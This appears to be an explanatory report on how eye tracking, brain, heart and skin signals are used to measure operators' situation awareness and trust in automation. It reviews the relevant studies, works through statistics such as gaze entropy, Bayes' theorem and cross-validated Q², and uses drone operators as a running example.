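An operator who only monitors a machine may go an hour without making a decision, which leaves evaluators little behavior to score. But the operator's eyes move several times a second, and an eye tracker can record, for example, when a drone operator looked at the battery panel and for how long. These records are good evidence of what the operator had a chance to notice, but weaker evidence of what they understood or how much they trust the drones, because people look away from a machine for many reasons.

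### From camera images to measures

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea. Each person first looks at dots in known positions so that the software can match views of the eye to points on the screen. After this calibration, the tracker produces a stream of gaze positions and pupil sizes. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, recorded 250 positions a second from people who sat with their chins on a rest, about 80 cm from a monitor. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching four engine gauges with the help of an alarm that was false 30% of the time.

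Software then separates the stream into fixations, during which the eye stays almost still, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. One common method counts any movement faster than a threshold, such as 30 degrees per second, as a saccade. At 250 positions a second, successive positions are 4 milliseconds apart. A shift of 0.02 degrees between them is therefore a speed of 5 degrees per second, which counts as part of a fixation, and a shift of 1 degree is 250 degrees per second, which counts as part of a saccade. People take in very little during a saccade, so researchers concentrate on fixations.

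Next, researchers mark out areas of interest on the display. Sato and colleagues used one area for the joystick task and another for the gauges. They calculated the percentage of time people fixated on each, and the proportion of saccades that went from one to the other. The most common eye measures are these:

| Measure | What it records | What researchers usually take it to indicate |
|---|---|---|
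| Fixation count or rate | Number of fixations on an area, in total or per minute | How often the operator checks it |
| Dwell time | Time spent fixating on an area, often as a percentage | How much attention it gets |
| Gaze entropy | How unpredictable the operator's gaze is | How attention moves around the display |
| Blink rate | Blinks per minute | Visual demand (fewer blinks) or fatigue (more blinks) |
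| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | Mental effort (a wider pupil), if the light stays constant |

Entropy needs more explanation. Suppose two drone operators each divide their fixations equally among a map, a camera view and a battery panel. The first always goes around them in the same order, while the second is equally likely to go next to either of the other two. Their dwell times may be identical, but their scanning is different. If *p*ᵢ is the share of fixations in area *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that someone looking at area *i* looks at area *j* next, then

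stationary gaze entropy = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

gaze transition entropy = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂ *p*ᵢⱼ

Stationary entropy depends only on how evenly gaze is spread, so it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for both operators. Transition entropy is 0 for the first operator, whose next look is always predictable, and 1 bit for the second. In a similar joystick-and-gauges task, *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024) found that both kinds of entropy fell when the joystick task needed more continuous watching.

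Researchers disagree about which state of mind each eye-tracking measure reflects. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators and used pupil size to measure workload, entropy to measure awareness and dwell time to measure trust. Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani (2025), in *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators*, reviewed research that uses gaze to measure drone operators' workload. One camera can therefore supply figures for workload, awareness and trust, but this does not establish that the figures measure those states.

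### Looking without noticing

Looking at something is neither necessary nor sufficient for noticing it. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018), 86 students watched six dials with randomly moving pointers and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. The researchers recorded whether each student fixated on the relevant dial within half a second before or after a crossing, and whether the student pressed the bar in the same period.

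| | Looked at the dial | Did not look at it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the bar | 20,839 (60.8%) | 5,208 (28.4%) |
| Did not press it | 13,445 (39.2%) | 13,135 (71.6%) |

Students were about twice as likely to respond to a crossing if they had looked at the dial. They still missed 39% of the crossings they had looked at, and these made up half of all misses. A system that warned operators only about things they hadn't looked at would have given no warning of these.

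Students also responded to 28% of crossings on dials they had not looked at. They may have seen the pointer in their peripheral vision, or noticed a moment earlier that it was about to cross. But some of these responses were probably accidental. The pointers made about one crossing per second and all six dials shared one key, so a press meant for one dial could have counted for another.

Drivers have the same problem. De Winter and colleagues note that in a sizeable share of collisions, the driver looked but failed to see, or was staring or daydreaming. A driver thinking about an argument at home may look at a stopped car for two seconds without noticing it.

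### Does gaze predict performance better than probes?

The students also did a version of SAGAT. They watched seven 90-second videos, and after each one the screen went blank and they drew the positions of all six pointers on paper. Their probe score was the percentage of the 42 pointers they placed on the correct side of the threshold. Their gaze score was the percentage of crossings for which they had looked at the correct dial.

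Across students, gaze scores correlated at 0.78 with the percentage of crossings detected, while probe scores correlated at only 0.20. For individual crossings, the correlation between looking and responding was 0.31. The correlation across students is much higher because each gaze score averages about 600 crossings, which removes most of the chance variation. Gaze was therefore a good measure of which students monitored well, but a much worse measure of whether a student had noticed a particular event.

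De Winter and colleagues conclude that eye movements measure awareness more effectively than SAGAT does, but their comparison favored eye movements. The gaze and performance scores cover the same crossings in the same one-second windows, so a student who paid little attention to a video would do badly on both. The SAGAT score was also unreliable. It averaged 57.7%, when guessing would give 50%, and with 42 answers per student, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6, so little of the variation reflected real differences between students. This implies a reliability of only about 0.2, and correcting for it would raise the SAGAT score's correlation with performance from 0.20 to about 0.4.

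The dials were also unusually hard to remember because their pointers moved at random and had no bearing on what people had to do. De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably answer probes better in a meaningful task, such as running a power plant. A drone operator, for example, can remember that a battery is low because it affects what to do next.

### Gaze and direct measures of awareness

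Studies with more varied tasks have had mixed results. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) searched seven databases and found 25 articles on experiments that used both a direct measure of awareness, such as SAGAT, SPAM or SART, and a physiological one, most commonly eye tracking. Fixation rate, fixation count and dwell time often correlated with the direct measures, but blink rate and pupil size did not. One likely reason is that people have some control over where they look and tend to look at what they want to know about, but don't choose how wide their pupils are.

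Studies using SAGAT give modest support for a link between eye movements and situation awareness. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, ten of the studies used SAGAT or a variant, and four of those found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. A study that tests five unrelated measures has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant correlation by luck. At that rate, the chance of four or more such results in ten studies is about one in six. Small studies can also miss real correlations, so the six studies that found none do not show that gaze and awareness are unrelated.

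Three of the five studies that used SART also found a correlation between its ratings and eye measures. This is poor evidence that gaze measures awareness, because workload affects both SART ratings and eye movements. More encouragingly, when eye measures did not correlate with direct measures of awareness, they were still associated with performance, and more strongly than the direct measures were.

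A separate review of driving studies did find a link between pupil size and awareness, but *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that it did not report how the studies had measured awareness. If they used self-ratings, for example, the link could reflect how hard people were working rather than their awareness.

### Why gaze mainly concerns perception

Suppose a drone operator looks for two seconds at a panel that shows 22% charge. She may have only read the number, or she may also have realized that it is too low for the flight home and worked out that the drone has six minutes left. The gaze record is the same in both cases, so it is evidence mainly about level 1 awareness.

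The same display change can also affect scanning and understanding differently. Vogl and colleagues compared displays that explained what the automation was doing and why with displays that did not. The explanations changed how aviators scanned, but aviators were better at understanding the situation and predicting how it would develop when the displays had no explanations.

Gaze can occasionally provide indirect evidence of the higher levels of situation awareness. De Winter and colleagues describe a parked sports car with a driver inside and its front wheels turned toward the road. A rider who glances at it has probably realized that it might pull out, and experienced drivers are more likely than novices to look at such clues. But software can score this glance only if it can identify the car as relevant. Busy scanning may indicate good awareness at a crowded junction but distraction on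 an empty road with one hazard. Ford's monitor in the San Antonio crash, for example, didn't relate the driver's glances to the Honda.

### Do people look less at machines they trust?

Researchers use gaze to measure trust on the reasoning that people check a machine less if they expect it to work. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the usual method, in which researchers measure how often and how long people look at the area that shows what the machine is doing, and treat more looking as less trust. This method measures checking, so researchers have to test its link to trust. Gaze is more directly connected to reliance when the machine is a warning system, because an operator who looks at the gauges while the alarm is silent is not relying on its silence. In one experiment Patton describes, people glanced at an automated task more during such silences if the automation often missed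 targets.

Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016), in *Keep your scanners peeled*, tested the link between trust and monitoring with 35 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while they did a visually demanding task unrelated to driving. People who reported more trust tended to check the automation less often, and checking fell as trust rose during the session. The side task mattered because a driver with nothing else to do may watch the road to pass the time.

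Patton calculated an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, and suggested that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust. The correlation is stronger than the average of 0.15 between trust and dependence, but it is based on much less evidence, only three correlations. Two, −0.25 and −0.27, come from Hergeth's 35 drivers, and the third, −0.41, comes from six people in a 1996 experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray. Weighting by the number of people reduces the average to −0.27. Even for the 35 drivers, a correlation of −0.27 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.55 to 0.07.

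Patton also left out a fourth correlation, of +0.35 among 45 people, which would have weakened the unweighted average to −0.14. People in that study had to click to reveal extra information, which Patton argues takes much more effort than a glance. The distinction is reasonable, but it matters for anyone who supervises software, because opening a log file to check an agent's work is closer to clicking than to glancing at a gauge.

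Researchers at NASA and Old Dominion University combined three experiments in which people monitored an automated system (Sato, Inman and colleagues, *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust*, 2023). They used Lee and See's distinction between trust based on a machine's performance, on how it works, and on the purpose people designed it for. People who trusted the system's performance more looked at it less, but the researchers found no such relationship for the other two kinds of trust. This makes sense because people watching a machine mostly learn how well it is performing, so an operator's gaze may reveal little about whether they trust the manufacturer's intentions.

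Trust and gaze can also change in opposite directions over a longer period. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people work with a 70% reliable signaling system in three sessions. Performance-based trust rose, and people looked less at the task the system helped with. They suggest that repeated experience can help people calibrate their trust to what the system can do. But people may also have looked less because they were bored or had learned to check the gauges more quickly, and trust and gaze could both change with practice without affecting each other.

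### Other reasons for looking less

Overload can reduce looking and trust at the same time. When Karpinsky and colleagues made the joystick task harder in *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (2018), people looked less at the automated task and reported less trust in the signaling system, even though it was as reliable as before. An evaluator who had only the gaze data would have concluded that trust had risen, because less looking is usually interpreted as more trust. Patton cites another study in which a heavier load reduced looking without changing trust.

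The relationship between looking and trust can also reverse depending on which area researchers measure. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 people used a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes handed control back. Those with more trust looked longer and more often at the displays inside the car. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, likewise found that high-trust drivers paid more attention to entertainment videos. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, which combined gaze with skin conductance, found that people with more trust watched the road less. These results are consistent if trusting drivers shift their attention from the road to a screen, but more looking indicates less trust only when drivers are looking at the road.

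Looking less may also be efficient. Under the sampling theorem from signal processing, an observer must sample a signal twice per cycle of its fastest component to follow it fully. In the experiment by de Winter and colleagues, students therefore had to look at the slowest dial (0.03 cycles per second) every 17 seconds and the fastest (0.48 cycles per second) about once a second. The students adjusted their looking to the speed of the dials. Similarly, a drone operator who checks a slowly draining battery once a minute may be monitoring it well.

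Efficient operators should also look more at less reliable machines, but people don't always do this. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and divided their attention about equally among them. The paper suggests that people trusted the system as a whole instead of judging each display separately. Another possible explanation is that they didn't notice the difference in reliability, and their gaze can't show which is right.

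Finally, operators may look less because they are bored, which Vogl and colleagues identify as a risk when automation leaves people too little to do. Evaluators can often narrow down the explanation by checking what else was happening:

| Possible reason for looking less | What evaluators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Trust | High trust ratings, and more looking after a visible fault |
| Overload | Gaze fixed on another demanding task, and high workload ratings |
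| Boredom | Long stretches of gaze on nothing useful, and slow responses even to easy events |
| Efficient strategy | Few looks, timed to when the display is likely to change, with faults still caught |

These explanations can overlap. A bored operator may also trust the machine, and an overloaded one may have no choice but to leave it alone.

Gaze entropy is ambiguous too. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, found that people with more performance-based trust moved their eyes less predictably. But Cui and colleagues found that gaze becomes more predictable when a task needs more watching. More predictable gaze, or lower entropy, could therefore mean either that an operator trusts the automation less or that another task has become harder.

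### Eye tracking outside the laboratory

Eye trackers work best with a still head and steady light. De Winter and colleagues used a head support, but still excluded five of their original 91 participants because of computer faults, eye-tracker limitations or storage errors. Sato and colleagues lost data from two of the 40 people in their 2019 study. In a vehicle, vibration, changing light, caps and sunglasses make tracking harder, though extra infrared lamps can help with poor lighting. Some trackers are also uncomfortable to wear with ordinary glasses. *Measuring Situation Awareness* adds that results vary with age and eye color, and that the tracker must be calibrated for each person. Only 12% of the studies in the driving review took place in real-life settings.

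Pupil size is especially hard to use in the field. Mental effort usually widens the pupil by about half a millimeter at most, while lighting can change its size by several millimeters. When a drone operator turns from a dark map to a bright camera view, the pupil shrinks even if the work has become harder. Evaluators would have to keep the brightness of both displays similar or measure the light reaching the eye and correct for it.

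Small errors in gaze position matter more as displays become more crowded. At a distance of 80 cm, an error of 1 degree moves the recorded gaze by 1.4 cm on the screen. That was harmless in the dial experiment, where each area of interest was about 12 cm wide, but it could make a look at one drone's battery register as a look at the drone listed below it. Evaluators can check for errors by asking operators to look at known points during and after a session, and can reduce their effect by making areas of interest larger than the expected error. These steps may not be enough when two objects lie in almost the same direction, as when Ford's monitor recorded a look at the phone above the steering wheel as a look at the windshield.

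## What do signals from the brain, heart and skin reveal?

An eye tracker can record that a drone operator looked at a low battery reading, but not whether she took it in. Researchers hope that signals from the brain, heart and skin will help them tell. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, they have used brain activity to measure all three levels of awareness. One such measure predicted how aware people were even after researchers accounted for workload. The evidence on trust is weaker, because the signals that change when people lose trust in a machine also change when they are surprised, stressed or working hard.

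### How researchers record the signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp through electrodes, usually in a cap. These voltages, millionths of a volt in size, come from large numbers of brain cells acting together. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) tracks changes in blood oxygenation. Active brain tissue receives more oxygenated blood, which absorbs near-infrared light differently from deoxygenated blood. A headband shines this light through the forehead, and changes in the light that returns indicate how active the brain tissue near the surface is.

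Researchers measure heart rhythm with electrodes on the chest or a light sensor on the finger or earlobe, and skin conductance with two electrodes on the fingers or palm. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and people can't consciously control their sweat glands. *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US Army, describes how most of these signals behave.

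| Signal | How fast it responds | Common features | What disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Milliseconds | Power in frequency bands, responses to particular events | Blinks, muscle activity, sweat, loose electrodes, nearby electronics |
| fNIRS | Several seconds | Level or variance of oxygenated blood | Heartbeat, breathing, head movement |
| Heart rhythm | Seconds for rate, usually minutes for variability | Heart rate, variation between beats | Breathing, posture, movement, age, fitness |
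| Skin conductance | One to three seconds | Overall level, size and number of brief responses | Temperature, hand movement, electrode placement |

Software splits the EEG into frequency bands, much as an audio equalizer separates bass from treble. The most useful bands here are theta (4–8 cycles per second), alpha (8–13) and beta (13–30). In the textbook pattern, harder mental work raises theta at the front of the head and lowers alpha farther back. Researchers often combine the three bands:

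engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

If an operator's beta, alpha and theta power are 6, 8 and 4, the index is 6/12, or 0.5. If she then grows drowsy and her alpha rises to 12 and her theta to 8, the index falls to 6/20, or 0.3.

Heart-rate variability is calculated from the gaps between heartbeats. If four successive gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the average is 820 milliseconds, or 73 beats per minute. Successive gaps differ by 50, 60 and 50 milliseconds. Squaring these differences, averaging them and taking the square root gives 54 milliseconds, a common measure of variability called RMSSD. Stress usually raises heart rate and lowers variability. Researchers often calculate variability over five minutes, which is too long to pick out a ten-second period when an operator lost track of a drone.

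Skin conductance can respond to a single event, but people also typically produce one to three brief responses a minute without any identifiable cause. If evaluators look for a response within a three-second window after each seeded fault, about 5% to 14% of the windows will contain one of these by coincidence. Responses also fade with repetition, often after two to eight presentations, so an operator's skin conductance may stop responding to faults that she still notices.

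### Does brain activity follow awareness?

*Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared brain signals directly with SAGAT scores. Participants did simulated cockpit tasks (the Multi-Attribute Task Battery) at three levels of difficulty. In a fourth condition, they only monitored while automation did the tasks. The researchers recorded EEG from 29 people and fNIRS from 24, including 18 who provided both. They also measured workload with NASA-TLX.

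People scored about half as high on SAGAT when they monitored the tasks as when they did them themselves. The engagement index, recorded toward the back of the head, predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers controlled for workload, task difficulty, performance and differences between people. This is good evidence that the index contains some information about awareness that workload ratings do not.

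The index may measure effort rather than awareness, even if it predicts awareness after adjustment for NASA-TLX scores. NASA-TLX measures workload imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part of workload's influence. If people who try harder also notice more, an index of effort could still predict awareness. A statistically significant link also doesn't establish how accurately the index can estimate one operator's awareness.

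Festa and colleagues could also tell from EEG whether someone was performing or monitoring, with 76% accuracy. The baseline for comparison depends on the mix of cases. If the two were equally common, guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the experiment's three performing conditions and one monitoring condition counted equally, always answering "performing" would be right 75% of the time. Evaluators also need to know which of the operators watching a drone fly itself have lost track, and they already know who is watching and who is flying.

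Other studies disagree about whether the engagement index reflects workload. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026), in *Windows into the mind*, found that it did not change as they made a memory task in a flight simulator harder, which makes it more plausible that Festa and colleagues found something other than workload. However, *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* cites a study in which the index was the best feature for classifying workload on a version of the same cockpit tasks. It also cites a study of real flights in which the index rose in difficult conditions while pilots missed more of the sounds they were supposed to detect, so a pilot can be fully engaged in flying and still fail to hear an alarm.

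The fNIRS results are inconsistent. In the 2025 experiment, variation in oxygenated blood predicted how well people performed but did not correlate with their awareness. *EEG and fNIRS are associated with situation awareness (hazard) prediction* (Festa, Bracken and colleagues, 2024) linked both signals to how well people predicted hazards while driving. The results may differ because fNIRS is more closely related to projection than to the other levels of awareness, or because the two experiments used different tasks.

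Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their review of physiological measures. EEG studies consistently reported links with awareness, while results for heart measures were mixed. There were too few EEG studies for firm conclusions, however, and their results may look consistent because small studies that found no link went unpublished. The EEG studies also used different features. Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, list resting alpha power before the task, differences in alpha between the two sides of the head, and ratios between bands. A resting measurement might help predict which operators will stay aware, but it can't show when an operator loses track of a drone.

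A more targeted approach is to measure the brain's response each time the eyes settle on something, which could help distinguish noticing it from only looking at it. *An Eye-Fixation Related Electroencephalography Technique* (2024) reports 88% accuracy in predicting drivers' awareness this way. As with the 76% figure, how good this result is depends on how often the drivers were aware.

### Can researchers detect trust in the brain?

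In 2018, Akash, Hu and colleagues built a model that classified people's trust in a machine from EEG and skin conductance. Other teams have since tried similar methods, including with construction robots, and have often found activity at the front of the head useful. However, a model can classify trust correctly by detecting a different reaction. If people distrust a machine because it has just made an error, the model may be detecting their surprise. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites the 2018 work as an example of EEG signals that indicate surprise and violated expectations.

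Some researchers use EEG to study people's surprise at errors. When people see someone else make an error, their EEG typically shows a negative shift followed by a positive one, within roughly a third of a second. In two experiments, the positive shift was smaller when the error came from an automated agent that people trusted less or that was less reliable. This makes sense because people are less surprised by an error from a machine they expect to fail.

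The brain's response to errors is hard to use with operators. Researchers need to know exactly when each error became visible, and they usually average many responses to remove unrelated brain activity. If a drone's image software is 99% accurate and researchers need 30 errors for the average, the operator must review about 3,000 images. A weak response is also ambiguous. The operator may have expected the error because she distrusts the software, or missed it because she trusts it so much that she has stopped checking.

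*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) tested how brain activity and pupil size vary with a machine's accuracy. The researchers analyzed data from 28 people who each used three music recommenders. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender predicted whether the person would like it. The researchers knew the right answer from ratings each person had given about three months earlier. One recommender was right 80% of the time, one 50% and one 20%. People rated their trust after every ten excerpts, and from the first rating onward they trusted the more accurate recommenders more.

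Theta activity at the front of the head followed a different pattern. It was lowest with the 80% recommender and higher with the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Theta could therefore help identify the most trusted recommender but not distinguish moderate from low trust.

Cheung and colleagues suggest that theta reflects the extra mental control people need when a system is uncertain, but this doesn't fully explain the results either. A recommender that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, because people can reverse its predictions. If theta reflected only uncertainty, it should have been equally low with both recommenders. Reversing the predictions may take effort, which would also raise theta.

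Pupil size did not differ among the recommenders overall, only for excerpts that the recommender had said the person would dislike. If the person actually liked the song, pupils were wider with the 80% recommender and narrower with the 20% recommender. (One figure caption reverses these directions.) Cheung and colleagues attribute this to surprise, reasoning that people had learned that a "dislike" prediction from the 20% recommender usually meant a song they would enjoy, so they were surprised when such a prediction was right.

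The study linked both trust and theta activity to the recommender's accuracy, but it did not test whether people with more of it reported less trust. The stakes were also very low, since trusting the wrong recommender led at worst to ten seconds of disappointing music.

### Heart, skin and facial responses to automated driving

Researchers use heart rate as a sign of trust because they expect people to be less stressed when working with a machine they trust, but this is not always true. An operator who trusts a drone completely may have a racing heart because the mission is dangerous, and one who distrusts it may be calm because he has switched the autopilot off. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the evidence for heart-based measures as mixed and reports limited success in measuring trust in automation from heart-rate variability.

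Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, showed 70 people videos of two real rides in self-driving cars. One car drove smoothly, while the other got into difficulty at a construction zone and did not clearly explain why it needed help. Average trust was about 5.2 out of 7 after the smooth ride and 3.4 after the faulty one. Average heart rate was higher during the faulty ride, but the average skin conductance response did not differ.

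The heart-rate difference was also too small to be much use for judging individuals. If the changes in heart rate were normally distributed, about four in ten people had no increase during the faulty ride. The faulty ride also included road workers, a support call and abrupt stops, any of which might have affected heart rate regardless of trust.

Avetisyan and colleagues also compared heart rate in successive ten-second periods between people who had first been told about the risks of self-driving cars and people who had been told about the benefits. They interpreted several differences as changes in trust. But when the car's errors began, heart rate fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the groups also differed through most of the error-free ride. Researchers can explain almost any such pattern afterwards in terms of trust, so *Measurement of Trust in Automation* recommends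 that they predict beforehand how a signal will change.

Facial expressions did not reveal when people felt unsafe in one study, even though fear looks different from concentration. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) had 32 people turn a knob to report their comfort during automated rides in a moving simulator. Comfort fell furthest when the car drove more dynamically and braked for a pedestrian crossing the road. The researchers analyzed 24 people's faces during that ride, and 15 showed no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression.

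The researchers also watched the recordings and found no obvious facial reactions that the software had missed, so the result is probably not explained by the software being relatively poor at recognizing fear. People felt uncomfortable without showing it, and an evaluator who relied on their faces would have concluded that most of them were untroubled.

Skin conductance differed between the dynamic driving style and a calmer one. But the dynamic style also moved people's bodies more forcefully, so the difference may not have come from feeling unsafe. Van Elburg and colleagues point out that skin conductance responds in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and workload.

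### One signal, many causes

Even careful experiments have trouble separating mental states that affect the same signal. Hamann and Carstengerdes tried to separate workload from mental fatigue in two experiments. In the first, 35 people did the memory task at four levels of difficulty for about 45 minutes, short enough to limit fatigue. In the second, people did it at one moderate level for 90 minutes, so they became tired while their workload stayed roughly constant. Theta at the front of the head rose with both workload and fatigue. The fNIRS results did not clearly separate the two either.

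Workload and fatigue can both raise theta activity, so an evaluator who sees a drone operator's theta rise can't tell whether the operator is overloaded or has been working for too long. An overloaded operator may need fewer drones, while a tired one may need a break. Workload usually lowers alpha activity and fatigue raises it, so an operator who is both overloaded and exhausted may have normal alpha activity.

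A signal with several causes can be a poor guide even if it detects most lapses. Suppose an operator loses awareness 20% of the time. A signal appears in 80% of those periods, but workload or stress also produces it in 30% of the periods when awareness is intact. Out of 100 periods, evaluators would expect:

| | Awareness lost | Awareness intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 16 | 24 | 40 |
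| No signal | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the operator has lost awareness when the signal appears:

P(lost | signal) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

A lapse is twice as likely when the signal appears (40% rather than 20%), but an evaluator who treated every signal as a lapse would be wrong six times out of ten. Counting both false alarms and missed lapses as errors, this method classifies 72 of the 100 periods correctly. Assuming that the operator is always aware would be correct for 80 periods but would miss every lapse.

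If the signal appeared in every period of lost awareness, the share of signals that indicate a real lapse would rise only from 40% to 45%. Cutting false signals from 30% to 10% of aware periods would instead raise it to 67%. For an operator who loses awareness only 5% of the time, just 12% of the original signals would indicate a real lapse.

Waiting for the signal to repeat may not help either. If a heavy workload caused the first signal, it will probably cause the next one too, so ten signals in a row may be little more informative than one.

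Sekkati and colleagues warn that if a machine acts on the signal, false alarms can lead to unnecessary intervention, alert fatigue and a loss of trust, while missed lapses leave operators without help when they need it. It is safer to use the signal to help evaluators decide when to ask a probe question. In this example, a probe asked when the signal indicates a lapse would find one 40% of the time instead of 20%. Evaluators should also ask probes when the signal doesn't indicate a lapse, to estimate how many lapses it misses.

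### Separating the possible causes

To find out whether a signal reflects trust or merely arousal, researchers can vary a machine's reliability and the stressfulness of the task separately. For example, drone operators could use reliable and unreliable software, with and without bursts of loud noise that have nothing to do with the drone. If the changes work as intended, the two kinds of signal should behave differently:

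| Software | Surroundings | A signal of trust | A signal of arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Quiet | High | Low |
| Reliable | Noisy | High | High |
| Unreliable | Quiet | Low | Low |
| Unreliable | Noisy | Low | High |

Researchers would still need trust and stress ratings in all four conditions, because noise may reduce trust and unreliable software may be stressful. They should also include surprising events unrelated to trust, such as a harmless change in the display's color. A signal that responds equally to these events and to the software's errors probably indicates surprise.

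To separate awareness from workload, researchers need to change one while keeping the other steady. They could raise workload by adding mental arithmetic that is easy enough for operators to still keep track of the drones. They could then lower awareness without reducing workload by automating part of the flying and giving operators an equally demanding but unrelated task. In both cases, a signal of awareness should follow the probe scores and a signal of workload should follow the workload ratings. Hamann and Carstengerdes note that studies using machine learning to classify workload often leave out the ratings and performance data needed to check that workload changed as intended.

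To control for fatigue, Hamann and Carstengerdes recommend keeping tasks under about 45 minutes, asking people how tired they are and excluding those who arrive too sleepy. They also randomized the order of difficulty levels so that the hardest did not always come last. In EEG studies, researchers should keep hand movements and displays as similar as possible across conditions, or they may mistake muscle activity or a response to a brighter screen for a change in awareness.

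Even with all these controls, some losses of awareness would not show up in physiological signals. Suppose a fault freezes a drone's battery reading at 80% while the real charge falls to 15%. An operator who checks the reading and believes it will be as attentive and calm as if it were correct. Her brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance would not show that she is wrong, but her answer to a probe about the battery would.

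## How accurately can models predict awareness and trust from several signals?

A signal with several causes is easier to interpret alongside other signals. For example, theta activity alone can't distinguish an overloaded drone operator from an exhausted one, but a model that also used blink rate might, because visual demand and fatigue affect blinking in opposite ways. The best model that combines signals predicts nearly half of the variation in people's probe scores, but it was tested on people whose other scores were in its training data. In related experiments that also tested models on new people, the models were less accurate. In one case, the share of variation predicted fell from 63% to 23%.

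### How researchers build and test a model

Each sensor has its own clock, so researchers first synchronize the recordings. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, measured the brain's response in the 300 milliseconds after each fixation, so a clock error of only 300 milliseconds would have matched every response to the wrong moment.

Software then reduces each recording to features, such as average heart rate or pupil size over a set period. People differ greatly even at rest, so researchers usually compare each feature with that person's baseline. Suppose Ana's pupils measure 3.0 mm before a flight and 3.3 mm during it, while Ben's measure 5.0 mm and 5.2 mm. Ana's pupils widen more, even though Ben's are wider throughout.

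Each set of features also needs a label, which is the score the model will learn to predict. This is usually a probe score or a trust rating from the same period. Several sensors can easily yield more features than there are labels, and some features will match the labels by coincidence. Researchers often weed these out with a method called LASSO, which chooses the coefficients *β* that minimize

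Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + *λ*Σ|*β*|

where *y* is a label and *ŷ* is the model's prediction. The *λ* term penalizes large coefficients and pushes the less useful ones to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model.

Finally, researchers fit the model and test it on data it has not seen. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts (folds), train the model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until every fold has been used for testing. They should select features using only the training folds, because selecting them from all the data lets the test answers influence the model.

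A common score for the test is Q², the share of variance that the model predicts in unseen data:

Q² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *ȳ* is the average label in the training data. Suppose four unseen probe scores are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the training average is 75%. Guessing 75% every time gives squared errors totaling 500. A model that predicts 70%, 72%, 72% and 78% reduces the total to 312, so Q² is 1 − 312/500, or 0.38. The typical error falls only from about 11 points to 9. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement on guessing the average, and a negative value means the model did worse than guessing the average.

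### A model inherits the faults of its label

Models that estimate awareness are trained on indirect measures of it, such as probe scores or SART ratings. A model trained on probe scores learns to predict answers to those probes, while one trained on SART ratings also learns the part of the rating that depends on how demanding the task felt. A high Q² therefore doesn't show that a model predicts awareness well if its labels measure awareness poorly. Kintz and Clark (2020), in *Unobtrusive Measurement and Autonomous Estimation of Human Internal Cognitive States*, acknowledge the difficulty of validating unobtrusive measures against standard ones that are not direct measurements either.

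Random error in the label also limits how accurately any model can predict it. If half of the variance in probe scores came from lucky guesses and the choice of questions, even a model that predicted every operator's true awareness perfectly would reach a Q² of only about 0.5. A Q² of 0.4 could be excellent for a label that noisy but mediocre for a more precise one.

### Predicting probe scores from six sensors

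Smith and colleagues recorded EEG, fNIRS, eye movements, heart rhythm, breathing and skin conductance from 31 people doing a modified version of the cockpit tasks that Festa and colleagues used. They stopped the 24-minute simulation 12 times at unpredictable moments. At each stop, they asked six yes/no questions about each of the three levels of awareness, drawn from a bank of 91. Each person experienced a different sequence of events, so the model could not do well by learning how people react to one particular failure.

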